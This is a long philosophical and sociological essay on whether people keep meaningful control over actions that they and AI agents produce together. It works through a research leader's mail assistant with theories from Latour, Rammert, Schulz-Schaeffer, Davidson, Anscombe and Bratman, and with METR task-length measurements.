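# Whether humans keep meaningful control over what they and AI agents do together

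## What is a jointly produced action, and what would controlling it mean?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by planning and taking several steps itself, using tools such as a mail account, a calendar or a web browser. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an AI agent in this sense. If someone asks an AI agent to "find a date for the group meeting", it may read five calendars, write to two people whose calendars it cannot open, wait for their answers and book a room. The person who asked chose none of those steps, but there would have been no meeting without her.

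The booking is a jointly produced action, an action whose course and result depend on both a person's choices and a program's choices. For the program, "choice" means only that it selects one of several possible steps. The person an AI agent acts for is its principal, a term from the economics of delegation. Whether the principal still controls the result is hard to judge, partly because "control" is often confused with a few related ideas.

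### From instruction to result

Most current AI agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to continue and produce text. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. The model's output triggers a tool, the tool acts in the outside world, and the result goes back into the model as input for the next step. The human user supplies the task at the start, clarifies it where necessary and approves actions that need approval.

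Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, divide such a run into three phases. In the specification phase, the principal defines the task and its constraints. In the action phase, the AI agent plans, breaks the goal into smaller goals and calls its tools. In the inspection phase, after the run ends with a result or a failure, the principal reviews what happened and revises her instructions for the next run.

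In their running example, the leader of a research group hands her professional correspondence to an AI agent, which sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines low-priority requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. The agent runs continuously and handles dozens of items an hour. Her correspondents include collaborators, students, journalists and administrative staff, and she may have to keep from one group what she can tell another.

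The handling of one message illustrates the phases. On Monday the research leader writes that the mail assistant should politely decline invitations to speak outside term if they involve travel, and should ask her about anything from a funder. On Wednesday an invitation arrives from a small college. The assistant checks the date against the university calendar, finds that it falls outside term, and writes and sends a refusal. On Friday she reviews the week's refusals and adds an exception for colleges where her former students teach. She decided in advance what sort of invitation to refuse, while the assistant judged that this one qualified and chose the wording and timing of the refusal.

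Baum and colleagues connect the three phases to Sheridan's account of supervisory control, an older theory from the study of automated machinery. In that account, a human supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine what to do, monitors it, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the outcome. Planning and teaching belong to the specification phase, and learning belongs to inspection. Monitoring and intervening would fall into the action phase, but if the research leader reads every reply before it goes out, the agent is only a drafting aid and saves her little of the time she hoped to gain by delegating. Most of her part therefore moves to specification and inspection.

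The end of a task matters too. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), an article on how OpenAI's own researchers use AI agents, notes that work that appears complete can contain mistakes that people must then spend considerable time fixing, so a principal who checks only whether the task is marked "done" learns very little about it.

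### Two meanings of "agent"

Philosophers and software engineers mean different things by "agent". In philosophy, an agent is usually someone who pursues her own ends and can answer for what she does. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports on a May 2026 symposium in Montréal, where the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre named three dimensions of agency in this sense: interaction with an environment, adaptation to it, and self-direction. In his view, AI agents have the first two but lack self-direction because their goals come from outside.

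Miehling and colleagues, writing from the engineering side, largely agree about the gap. They call the conditions that AI researchers place on agency "significantly looser" than those for human beings, and their own definition is a good specimen. A system has what they call functional agency if it meets three conditions:

- it generates actions in the direction of some objective, using information from its environment;
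- it can represent how actions relate to outcomes;
- it adapts its behaviour when that relation changes, so that it keeps up or improves its performance.

A thermostat fails the second and third conditions, while a self-driving car meets all three to some degree. The definition doesn't require the system to choose its own objective, and Miehling and colleagues say explicitly that functional agency is autonomy in means, not ends. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, find the same division in current practice, where a passenger names the destination or an engineer names the coding task, and the system is free to form sub-goals and carry out plans. They qualify this with "for now", because the general idea of agency doesn't require goals to come from outside the agent.

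Jeff Sebo, another philosopher at the Montréal symposium, thought that people should stop asking whether AI systems are "really" agents. He distinguished minimal agency (goal-directed behaviour that adapts to circumstances) from intentional agency, which adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and from rational agency, which adds the capacity to revise those in response to reasons. He also warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than people, whose biology and upbringing shape their goals too. That is a fair objection to basing a theory of mind on where a goal came from, but it matters less for control. Control depends on whether the mail assistant works towards the research leader's goal or a different one, and we can ask that without deciding whether the program has goals in the full human sense.

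Calling the mail assistant an AI agent therefore leaves open whether it acts in the philosopher's sense. "Actor" is a more neutral word for whoever or whatever people attribute an action to.

### Contribution, control, oversight, responsibility

If someone asks whose doing the refusal to the small college was, the answer depends on which of several relations to it they mean.

One is causal contribution, which means helping to bring an outcome about. The organiser at the college contributed to the refusal, since without her invitation there would have been nothing to refuse, but nobody would say that she controlled it. The engineers who trained the language model also contributed, as did whoever keeps the mail server running. It takes little to contribute to an outcome, so neither a program's heavy contribution nor the principal's own is enough to show whether she controlled it.

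Controlling a joint action requires more than contributing to it. As a first approximation, a person controls some aspect of an outcome if that aspect would have been different had she wanted it to be. (The theory of meaningful human control refines this by requiring that the system's behaviour respond to the relevant human reasons, and that at least one person involved understand the system and be in a position to answer for it.) In Chai and Railton's example of a driverless taxi, the rider gives the destination and the vehicle does the rest, since a taxi would be no use to the public if riders had to specify every manoeuvre. Suppose the rider names the airport and falls asleep. She controls where the ride ends without overseeing any of it, because the taxi would have gone to the railway station had she named that instead.

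The taxi passenger does not control the lane, the speed or the braking, and she probably doesn't mind. Control is always over some aspect of an outcome, and a person can control one aspect but not another. It is fairly clear which aspect of a taxi ride the passenger cares about, but much less clear which aspects of the mail assistant's work matter to the research leader. She cares about which invitations it refuses, whether a reply hints at an unpublished result, and how a refusal will sound to a nervous student. She may not have thought of some of these when she wrote her instructions.

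Human oversight is a practice in which people watch, correct or constrain a system while it is in use. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes it a central safeguard for high-risk systems, and Baum and colleagues note that most major frameworks for governing AI treat it as indispensable. But a person can carry out this practice without controlling anything. Suppose the university assigns an administrator to watch the mail assistant's outgoing replies. He sees each one a few seconds after it has left. He does not know which results are confidential, he cannot recall a message, and he has no authority to change the instructions. He does his job as described, yet every reply would have been the same without him. This could be called oversight in name only, and Baum and colleagues would probably agree, since they distinguish a role that someone genuinely occupies from one that is "merely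 formally assigned". Because a person can be assigned to oversee a system without gaining control of it, whether oversight gives anyone control has to be checked case by case.

A person can also be held responsible for an action she did not control. Suppose the company behind the research leader's mail assistant replaces the underlying model overnight, without notice, and the next morning the assistant sends a long-standing collaborator a curt refusal that the old version would not have sent. The research leader did not want this, did not know about the change and was not careless, but the collaborator will still expect an explanation from her. Baum and colleagues call this kind of duty strict moral answerability. It holds regardless of fault, and they base it on the principal's earlier opportunity to take precautions. A philosopher who thinks responsibility requires control will reply that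 she owes the collaborator only courtesy. On either view, her apology is not evidence that she controlled the message.

Confusing these relations can lead people to overestimate or underestimate human control. A company can treat naming an overseer as proof of control, and a critic can conclude that control has been lost because the software made most of the choices.

### How much happens in between

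Much of this matters in practice because AI agents now take far more than two or three steps before they stop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this by a "time horizon", which it explains in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR establishes how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each model, it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is one half. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

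On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks to the test suite. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the most recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

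The week measures a task's difficulty in human working time, not how long the program runs. METR says AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the principal would have less than a week to follow a week's worth of steps. The figure also needs discounting, because the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, as Faisal notes, and because the long tasks that models do well on are ones where a computer can check the answer. Results are worse where success takes judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful.

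Ordinary work is harder still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the success rate of AI agents working alone on the company's own research at 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours as of October, up from 23% and 13% in March. The commentator Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He calculates that the horizon on real tasks, meaning the task length at which AI succeeds four times out of five, is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI.

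Correspondence is closer to messy office work than to a well-specified programming task, so a working week is probably too generous a figure for the mail assistant. But the research leader's difficulty doesn't depend on that figure. Each reply is quick and easy, but at thirty messages an hour the assistant makes 240 small decisions in an eight-hour day, and the research leader doesn't see most of them. A principal can lose sight of the steps when there are many short tasks, as well as when one task is very long.

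### Two doubts about control

The first doubt is that no single party performs a jointly produced action. The refusal to the college resulted from the research leader's instruction, the model's reading of it, the engineers' training of the model and the organiser's invitation, and it seems arbitrary to call any one of these the source. Miehling and colleagues hold that interaction between people, AI agents and their surroundings can give the whole system "a type of (collective) agency". The hybrid-agency thesis is a stronger claim, that agency belongs only to the combination of human and technology and to none of its parts. If that is right, it is hard to see who could control the action.

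The second doubt is whether the research leader has done enough, even granting that she is an actor in her own right. Her instruction to "keep unpublished work confidential" does not specify which sentence to cut from which reply. A human secretary would work that out from professional training and years in the same office, and she could ask him whether he saw why confidentiality mattered. Baum and colleagues point out that an AI agent has had no such upbringing, and that talking to it is not guaranteed to correct its dispositions. If she approved every message, she would no longer be delegating, while occasional checks of the general pattern would be too coarse to protect her commitments. She is left with a general instruction given in advance, which may be too vague to count as control over any particular thing the mail assistant does. This worry would remain even if the hybrid-agency thesis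 were false.

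## How do sociologists divide action between people and machines?

Sociologists were arguing about actions that people and things produce together decades before anyone used a language model to write letters. Bruno Latour, a French sociologist, used examples such as guns and speed bumps to argue that things act as well as people. Werner Rammert, a German sociologist of technology, thought this drew too few distinctions, and he graded machines by what they can do. Some more recent authors reject both approaches and treat agency as a status that people grant, so a program has it only if others treat it as answerable.

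### Guns, speed bumps and seat belts

Actor-network theorists study people and things as members of the same networks, without assuming that the people do all the acting. Latour, the best-known of them, wanted to "give activity back to objects" in *On Technical Mediation* (1994). His most quoted example is the gun. One side of the American gun debate argues that guns kill, and that having one in her hand turns a harmless citizen into a criminal. The National Rifle Association argues that a gun is a neutral tool that at most makes a killing more efficient.

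Latour thinks both sides go wrong by looking for the action in either the person or the gun. An angry person who picks up a gun becomes someone who may shoot, and the gun is no longer the object that lay in a drawer. A new composite actor, the person-with-a-gun, fires the shot. As the online-course provider FutureLearn summarizes the idea, neither the person nor the gun has an essence, and each changes in relation to the other. The same goes for social roles. *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action* (Schrape, 2025) reports that, in Latour's view, there would be no soldiers without weapons and no influencers without phones and platforms.

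Latour's other main idea is delegation, which means handing a person's task to an object. Suppose the engineers of a university campus want drivers to slow down. Instead of posting a policeman, they build a speed bump, and so "inscribe" the behaviour they want in concrete. Latour calls this a script. The bump also changes the driver's reason for slowing down, because someone who wouldn't do it for pedestrians may do it to protect his car's suspension. The engineers are no longer there, but they still affect how he drives. Delegation also requires users to adapt. Schrape retells Latour's history of the automatic door closer, which replaced porters and saved the cost of their wages, but obliged everyone else to get through the door at the right moment.

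In this theory, an actor is "any thing that does modify a state of affairs by making a difference". The mail assistant from the research leader's office qualifies, but so do the calendar it consults and the server that carries its messages. Latour's "actor" is therefore close to what most people would call a contributing cause. This definition is useful for finding forgotten contributors, such as the software company employee who chose the assistant's default tone, but much less useful for telling contributors apart. It counts both a speed bump and the mail assistant as actors, although the speed bump slows an ambulance just as it slows a teenager in a fast car, while the assistant sorts one invitation from another. Schrape concludes that attributing agency to all technology without distinction is only partly fruitful.

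Latour compares a driver who buckles her seat belt out of habit with one whose car won't start until she does. A policeman at the roadside sees a driver and a car obeying the law in both cases, and Latour asks where the morality lies. We can ask a similar question about control. The first driver could have driven without the belt and the second couldn't, so their control differs even though the result is the same. Even a complete description of what the driver and car did together therefore leaves out how much control the driver had.

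### Rammert's five levels

Rammert (2008), in *Where the action is*, credits Latour with bringing things back into sociology but complains of "a certain blindness towards observable actions and interactions". He also rejects the older view, which he traces to Kant and the engineer Reuleaux, that separates human action from machine operation altogether. In this view, people give themselves rules while machines carry out forced movements. Rammert accepts that the split may help to keep morality and causality apart, but he objects to using it to describe what happens when people work with advanced technology.

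People often act without thinking about what they are doing. Citing the French sociologist Jean-Claude Kaufmann, Rammert puts the share of human activities that involve reflected intentions at five percent, which is best read as a rough guess. A bank clerk who counts out five 100-euro notes may be thinking about lunch. A cash machine hands over the same notes, and it also checks the customer's identity and credit and stops if it detects misuse. If action requires reflection, much of what the clerk does in a day doesn't count as action. Rammert prefers to compare performances first, regardless of what the performer is made of.

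For technical objects he proposes five levels, and he shows with the example of a brake that one device can occupy any of them.

| Level | What marks it | Example | The brake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive | All movement comes from outside | Hammer | A simple mechanical tool |
| Semi-active | One aspect works by itself | Record player | A small motor applies it |
| Re-active | Feedback loops | Adaptive heating | It responds to a measuring instrument |
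| Pro-active | Programs that activate themselves | Car stabilisation | It monitors conditions and starts braking unprompted |
| Co-operative | Distributed units that coordinate themselves | Smart home | The brakes on different wheels communicate |

Rammert thinks the ordinary vocabulary of mechanics is enough to describe a hammer, or anything else on the first two levels and perhaps the third. He finds it worthwhile to talk of agency when a system can behave in more than one way, changes its behaviour in response to its surroundings, and looks for new information to decide what to do next.

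The mail assistant is at least pro-active, since it starts work when a message arrives, without anyone pressing a button. If it negotiates dates with other researchers' AI agents, it becomes co-operative. But the top of the scale fits present-day AI agents badly. Rammert reserves the highest level for coordination among units, so a smart home in which the blinds exchange signals with the heating ranks above a single AI agent that works through a long research task by itself. The scale also doesn't measure how many options a system has or how long it runs before anyone checks on it.

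The lower boundary is also hard to draw. A language model that only answers a question is re-active at most, while the same model with a mail account, a set of tools and a standing instruction is pro-active. Rammert expects this, because an object's level depends on its equipment and on how the parts connect. The research leader can therefore lower her assistant's level by changing how it is set up, for instance by having it draft a reply only when she opens a message.

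### Who flies the Airbus?

Rammert next asks who flies two hundred tourists to Tenerife. The natural answer is the pilot, who knows the destination, can intervene and can answer for the flight. But she works with a co-pilot and a flight controller, and communication between them was critical in some accidents. The airline chose the route and departure time, and it needed enough paying passengers for the flight to take place.

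Some of the plane's equipment, such as the engine or the rudder, contributes only as a cause, and Rammert himself says that calling this agency adds no real explanatory power. The autopilot is a harder case because its programs measure, compute and correct the plane's height, speed and direction for most of the flight, and the automatic landing system sometimes limits the pilot's ability to intervene.

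Rammert argues that a "hybrid constellation" of people, machines and programs flies the plane, and he calls this distributed agency. On this view, researchers should study how the activities connect and how much agency each part has in a given situation. He doesn't go as far as the hybrid-agency thesis, since his pilot and autopilot each keep some agency of their own. We say that the pilot flew the plane for much the same reason that we credit Descartes alone with "I think, therefore I am". Descartes had read and corresponded with other thinkers, and printers and generations of philosophy teachers made the sentence famous. Naming one author is efficient because it reduces a long chain of activity to something we can remember and teach.

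This describes who does what clearly better than either the lone pilot or Latour's undifferentiated network. It is less helpful on control, because Rammert's list of candidates includes everything from the pilot to the reservation software. The airline controls where and when the plane goes, and the pilot controls whether it diverts in a storm. The reservation software probably controls nothing about the flight, even though the plane might stay on the ground without it.

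Rammert has since made control more central to his work. His recent book, *Distributed Agency & Digital Technology*, is billed as a "post-ANT" (post-actor-network theory) programme. It examines how constellations distribute autonomy and control and how people attribute them. Its case studies include air traffic control, autonomous driving and video surveillance.

### Framed interactivity

The parts of a constellation need a way to work together, and in machines this has usually been hierarchy. A designer divides the task among specialised parts, fixes the order of steps and applies the same general rules every time. Engineers speak of a master-slave architecture, in which one unit commands and the others execute. Open systems are at the opposite end, with autonomous units that coordinate among themselves.

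Rammert uses the term "framed interactivity" for an intermediate arrangement in which technical units choose and adapt within a frame. Their activities run in parallel and are loosely linked, and the rules are flexible and specific to the situation. Rammert bases this idea partly on a study by the psychologist Edwin Hutchins, who watched a navigation team steer a warship with a damaged nautical system through the narrow harbour entrance at San Diego. One person searched for landmarks, another measured angles and a third drew lines on the chart. Hutchins found that the team needed no overall plan or hierarchy. Its members adjusted to each other until they settled into a common frame for their work.

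The mail assistant could work in any of these ways. Under hierarchy, it would be a filter that sends a form letter to anyone whose message contains the word "invitation" and a date in August. Under open autonomy, it would work out for itself what the research leader's correspondence ought to achieve. Under framed interactivity, it would follow the brief she gave it on Monday and use its own judgment in cases the brief doesn't settle.

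Rammert wrote in 2008 that designers had rarely implemented this mode. An AI agent with a written brief and a list of permitted tools now comes fairly close to it. Rammert says little about who sets the frame or who may change it, beyond hoping for frames that are "balanced and consented". On the warship, the frame developed as people worked within earshot of each other. The research leader sets part of her frame, but a software company whose staff she has never met sets the rest and can change it without asking her.

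### Three levels of action

Rammert's other scale grades actions where the five levels graded equipment. He developed it with Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, also a sociologist of technology. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, in *Technik und Handeln*, start from a gap between classical sociology, in which only human beings act, and everyday talk about software that works on our behalf. They took three levels from the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, but treated them as different levels of agency, so that a performance can reach one without reaching the next:

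- Causality means that a behaviour has effects, which can range from a brief disturbance to a lasting rearrangement.
- Contingency means that the actor could have behaved differently. At the low end it picks from a fixed menu, and at the high end it generates options of its own.
- Intentionality means that goals and reasons come into it. At the low end an observer ascribes simple dispositions to the actor, while at the high end a complex vocabulary of intentions guides what the actor does.

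Schrape describes the same model, drawing on its 2002 and 2023 versions, but gives the levels plainer names: effecting change, being able to act differently, and intentional explanation. These closely match the levels in Rammert's 2008 paper. A satellite navigation system is an example of the second level because, once it has a road network and criteria for judging routes, it calculates the options and selects one.

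The model becomes contentious at its third level. In 2008 Rammert conceded that a chess program cannot literally intend to win. He wanted sociologists to study how people use words like "want" and "plan" to steer or interpret a program, and to leave aside what intention really is. The 2023 version goes further, with the argument that most of our goals come from shared cultural patterns and are less our own than we like to think, and that if such patterns can exist in a culture, there is no compelling reason why they should not also exist in technical form.

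Schrape is not fully persuaded, because some human actions draw on personal experience far removed from the task, which no shared pattern covers. John Boyd Dunlop developed the air-filled bicycle tyre after years of working with rubber as a veterinarian, and Bette Nesmith Graham, a secretary who painted in her spare time, invented correction fluid for typing errors. Writing in March 2025, Schrape thought AI systems could not transfer experience in this way. That claim concerns their performance at one date, so it would be unwise to use it to draw a permanent boundary between people and machines.

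The mail assistant ranks fairly high on this second scale. Its refusal to the small college had a real effect, because the organiser had to find another speaker. It also showed a high degree of contingency, since it could have passed the invitation to the research leader instead, and it composed its own letter rather than choosing from preset options. The research leader steers it with words like "politely", and it writes out plans in ordinary language before acting on them, so by Rammert's practical test it has reached the third level.

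Giddens's test for the third level is whether an actor can explain what it did if someone asks. That works well enough for telling people from cash machines, but hardly for telling them from a language model, which will produce an explanation of almost anything. In *Agents without Agency*, a paper for a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, Timaite and Castelle note that the relation between such explanations and the model's earlier output is dubious. The model's explanation may have nothing to do with how the refusal came about, so it is a poor reason to say that intentions guided the refusal.

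### Instructing a program that nobody designed for the task

In a later lecture, *Wie sich erlernte von designter Technik unterscheidet* ("How learned technology differs from designed technology"), Schulz-Schaeffer (2026) argues that language models differ from earlier technology in a way that neither scale was designed to capture. A document scanner, for example, is a ready-made solution to a problem that someone defined in advance. To use it, you need to know what it can do and how to make it do it. A language model in its basic, pre-trained state contains no ready-made solutions. It has learned patterns from its training data that are not tied to any task, and Schulz-Schaeffer therefore concludes that language models are not tools.

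If so, we can't operate them as we operate tools. Pressing a scanner's button triggers a response that the designers built in, but a prompt doesn't, because the model treats it like any other input and matches it to learned patterns. Schulz-Schaeffer therefore thinks it misleading to call prompting "programming". It is closer to instructing a person, and many prompting techniques copy how people explain tasks to each other, for example by giving a sample answer or asking for the steps one at a time. In an example on one of his slides, ChatGPT answers *Abbey Road* when asked which LP the Beatles released eleven years before one of them was murdered. When the words "Think step by step" are added, it also names *Yellow Submarine*, which came out in the same year. A single pair of answers proves very little, but in this case someone got a different result by adding words that have nothing to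 do with the Beatles.

He then tries to classify prompting with distinctions from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Instrumental action applies technical rules to things, strategic action influences the decisions of a rational opponent, and communicative action coordinates plans through a shared understanding of the situation. Prompting resembles all three but doesn't fully fit any of them. Unlike someone using a scanner, the user has to consider how the model will "understand" her. But she can't offer it incentives, and it would make no sense to say that she and the model were agreeing on a plan. Instead, she finds wording that resembles patterns the model has learned.

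This explains the research leader's difficulty with "keep unpublished work confidential" better than either scale does. She knows what she means, but she doesn't know which learned patterns the words will trigger when a friendly journalist asks how the project is going. *A Sociological Eye on AI* (Solaroli and Garzonio, 2026), a review of recent sociological writing, draws on Schulz-Schaeffer's work to conclude similarly that the new configurations are neither fully under human control nor autonomous.

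His argument is strongest for the language model alone, but an AI agent also has designed parts, such as the mail program and its permissions. The research leader can only instruct the model to be discreet with journalists, but she can set the mail program to hold every message to a newspaper's address until she releases it. That setting works like the scanner's button. So the mail assistant is still partly a tool, and she controls it in two ways, which may differ a good deal in reliability.

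### Agency as a licence

Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024) argue in *The Matrix of AI Agency* that agency is "a socially granted license to issue actions" rather than an inherent quality of a system. An entity acquires this licence in social practices, and others continue to monitor it. On this view, sociologists should ask which abilities people attribute to an entity and how much power it has relative to others in its network. A driving licence is similar. Getting one normally takes some skill, but being able to drive doesn't give someone a licence, and an authority can withdraw it from a person who still drives well.

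Timaite and Castelle build on this to criticise AI research. They borrow an analysis by the linguistic anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, which divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is an actor's ability to control its behaviour, design it for a purpose, and anticipate how others will react. Accountability is whether others praise or blame the actor, accept its right to act, and hold it to duties. Timaite and Castelle then examine six influential definitions of "agent" from the 1990s, when AI researchers first took up the word in earnest. All six include control and design, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes any form of accountability, namely obligation. The six were chosen as typical examples and are not a survey, but they support the claim that the field defined its central term without the social half of agency.

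They also reject the idea that AI systems have "increasing" agency, and quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured". I think this conflicts less than it seems to with Rammert's scales, which rank performances by how much agency they show. His lower levels rank what a system does, and an observer can check whether a brake starts by itself without asking what anyone thinks of it. At his third level he looks at how people use the language of intention, which is already close to studying attribution. The disagreement is about whether "agency" should mean what a system does or what people attribute to it, and to understand control we need to know about both.

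One objection to the licence view is that people attribute agency very freely. Schrape recalls ELIZA, the 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking up keywords and turning them into questions. Some users attributed emotions to it, to the dismay of its author, Joseph Weizenbaum, who knew how simple the rules were. If treating something as an actor made it one, ELIZA would have qualified. Anicker and colleagues can reply that social practice grants and monitors the licence, so a user's private impression isn't enough. ELIZA had no such licence, since nobody let it prescribe anything. Timaite and Castelle quote Anicker and colleagues as saying that "not all entities can grant agency".

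Timaite and Castelle's example of a working licence is the self-driving car. California has allowed such cars to operate within limits and with insurance arrangements, and has also withdrawn permission. Present AI agents have no comparable standing. To show this, Timaite and Castelle ask whether you would blame an AI agent for a failure, when the models of 2025 could not learn from the reproach, and whether you would accept a gift from one and feel that you owed it something in return. Because such questions sounded absurd to them, they predicted that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent". People, including OpenAI's own researchers, have kept delegating work to AI agents anyway. People will evidently use software that has no settled social standing, which makes the lack of one more worrying.

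If a company persuades the public that its product is an agent in the full sense, it can more easily blame the product for damage. Timaite and Castelle call the extreme form "agency washing", in which AI agents would receive legal personhood and companies would avoid liability for what their products do. They think lawmakers are unlikely to grant that status soon. They establish that companies have a motive, but they don't document a company that has escaped liability in this way, and it would take experiments to show whether people really shift blame onto software. The motive doesn't depend on what the software can do, since a firm could relabel a fairly simple mail filter as an "autonomous colleague" without changing its code.

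### What follows for control

Suppose the mail assistant mentions an unpublished result in a reply to a journalist. Someone who follows Latour would trace the delegations and ask whether the research leader, the company that set the assistant's defaults, or the university that configured its mail wrote each script. This account predicts that control will gradually shift to absent designers and that users will stop noticing, as drivers stop thinking about the engineers who built the speed bump. It can't be used to determine how much control the research leader still has.

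Rammert's account does better on that point. As a system moves up his scales, the user can no longer command it as an instrument, and her control comes to depend on the frame and the exchanges within it. He writes that such users are neither masters of the machine nor slaves of the system, and that the question of mastery must be answered "case by case". One can test this prediction. If the research leader tightens the rule about unpublished work and the replies to journalists change accordingly, she controls that aspect of them. If the replies don't change, the frame doesn't give her that control. Schulz-Schaeffer's argument suggests that she will have more control where the frame consists of settings than where it consists of words.

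The licence view instead predicts who will have to answer for the leak, and how that might change if the company gave the assistant a name and a job title. We can't use it to determine whether the research leader could have prevented the leak, because people may hold her answerable either way. But people can also revoke a licence. For example, California's regulators can take a driverless car off the road even though they can't steer it.

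## Does a person's intention still cause the outcome when software chooses the steps?

On Monday the research leader decided that invitations of a certain kind should be politely declined, and on Wednesday the small college received a refusal. She was teaching when the message went out, and she had never heard of the college. Did she decline the invitation, or only set up something that declined it? The answer depends on how an intention must be connected to an event for the event to count as something a person did on purpose. Philosophers of action disagree about that connection, and most of their examples involve someone raising an arm or flipping a switch.

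### Reasons as causes

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains if you subtract the fact that your arm goes up from the fact that you raise it. The most widely accepted answer is that certain mental states caused the arm to rise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* traces the modern version of this causal theory to the philosopher Donald Davidson. He argued in 1963 that we explain an action by giving the person's desire for some end and their belief that the action would serve it, and that the desire and belief explain the action only if they caused it.

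Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber, who also sells cream soda. Larry wants both a haircut and a soda, and either desire would make the trip reasonable, but he went for the haircut. Davidson thought this could only mean that the desire for a haircut, not the desire for soda, caused him to go. Some philosophers have tried to explain such cases without causes. If Mary would eat her asparagus even if it didn't taste good, but not if it weren't healthy, then health is her reason, and they think we can say so without calling it a cause.

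Davidson also held that one action can have many descriptions. If someone flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a burglar outside, that is one action. It is intentional when described as flipping the switch or turning on the light, but not when described as alerting the burglar. Davidson wrote that "we never do more than move our bodies" and that "the rest is up to nature." Joel Feinberg called this range of descriptions the accordion effect, because we can stretch the description of an action to include its consequences.

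On this view, it doesn't matter that the research leader did nothing more after she finished typing on Monday. Someone who posts a letter to her aunt about a wedding informs her aunt of it, even though the post office delivers the letter. If the research leader's typing caused Wednesday's refusal, she declined the invitation by typing. Her action was intentional under the description "declining invitations to travel outside term". It is harder to say whether it was intentional under the description "declining this college". If the wording offended the organiser, she certainly didn't offend him on purpose.

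The accordion effect has the odd consequence that the less of an actor we take the mail assistant to be, the more of what it does counts as something its user did, though unintentionally. If a human secretary had written an insulting refusal, most people would say that he insulted the organiser, because he chose the words himself. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that software cannot take the secretary's place on Davidson's account, since it has no intentions that arise from within the system. If so, nobody else's action comes between the user's typing and the insult, and she is the one who insulted the organiser. Longin himself finds Davidson's standard too strict for classifying artificial systems and would replace it with a graded one.

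### Knowing what one is doing

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe started from what people know about their own actions. She described a man moving his arm up and down to operate a pump. He is pumping water into a house, and the water is poisoned. He can explain why he is moving his arm without watching himself, and if he said he hadn't been aware of pumping, then he wasn't pumping intentionally. Anscombe called this awareness practical knowledge. Ordinary knowledge has to fit the facts, but with practical knowledge, the action has to fit what the person knows. If the man thinks he is pumping and his hand slips off the handle, the mistake is in what he does, not in what he thinks.

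Delegation fits this account badly. If a colleague had asked the research leader on Wednesday why she was turning down the college, she would have had to ask which college he meant. She could find out only by reading her sent mail, and the colleague could have done the same. Zhang and Varshney describe a similar loss in creative work in *Conceptualizing Agency*. An artist who sketches a robot can explain every line, but if an AI tool draws the arm and someone asks about the shading, he can only say "that's just how the AI rendered it".

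People in groups also act without knowing everything they are doing together. Zhang and Varshney borrow an account of this from the philosopher Ben Laurence. A sailor who hauls a line in a storm may not know the captain's plan, but he can explain his hauling by what the crew is doing, and he relies on the captain to know the rest. Zhang and Varshney deny that anyone can rely on an AI tool this way, because it has no consciousness and doesn't grasp a shared aim. They assert this more than they argue for it, and the claim mostly concerns a person who defers to the software. The research leader is in the captain's position. A captain doesn't know who is hauling which line, but she knows without looking that the ship is making for harbour, and Laurence requires only that someone suitably placed in the group know this. The comparison is weaker for the crew, because a captain can ask a sailor what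 he was doing and usually believe the answer, while a research leader may not be able to trust the software's answer as much.

Davidson thought Anscombe required too much knowledge for an action to be intentional. His counterexample was a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. The man doesn't know whether the tenth is legible, but if it is, he made ten copies intentionally. The research leader is in much the same position on Wednesday. A follower of Anscombe could reply that the man can lift the sheets, look, and press harder. The research leader can do something similar when she reviews the week's refusals on Friday, but the college has already received its answer by then.

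Practical knowledge also doesn't require constant activity. A person who stops to cook a snack can still be in the middle of writing a letter. Similarly, the research leader can truly say during a lecture that she is turning down summer travel this year, and she knows this without checking her mail. Her practical knowledge extends only as far as her instruction. She has to read her correspondence to learn of the individual refusals, and on Anscombe's view they are not her intentional actions.

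### Plans, and who fills them in

Davidson's examples last only moments. Michael Bratman, an American philosopher, objected in the 1980s that they leave out what intentions do over weeks and months. Suppose you find a holiday in Daytona Beach and one in Poughkeepsie equally attractive. Once you settle on Daytona Beach, you stop deliberating, even though you still don't think it better. You can then book a hotel, and later decide what to pack. An intention has to resist second thoughts to be useful in this way, since there is no point in booking a room if you expect to change your mind tomorrow.

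Bratman also counted policies, such as exercising once a week, as intentions. The research leader's rule about invitations is such a policy. Like any plan, it is partial, and somebody has to fill in the steps as occasions arise. Normally the person who made the plan does this and makes each step fit her other plans. The research leader wouldn't refuse the small college's invitation in the same week that she meant to ask its librarian for access to an archive. The mail assistant can take account of that plan only if she has mentioned it somewhere the assistant can read.

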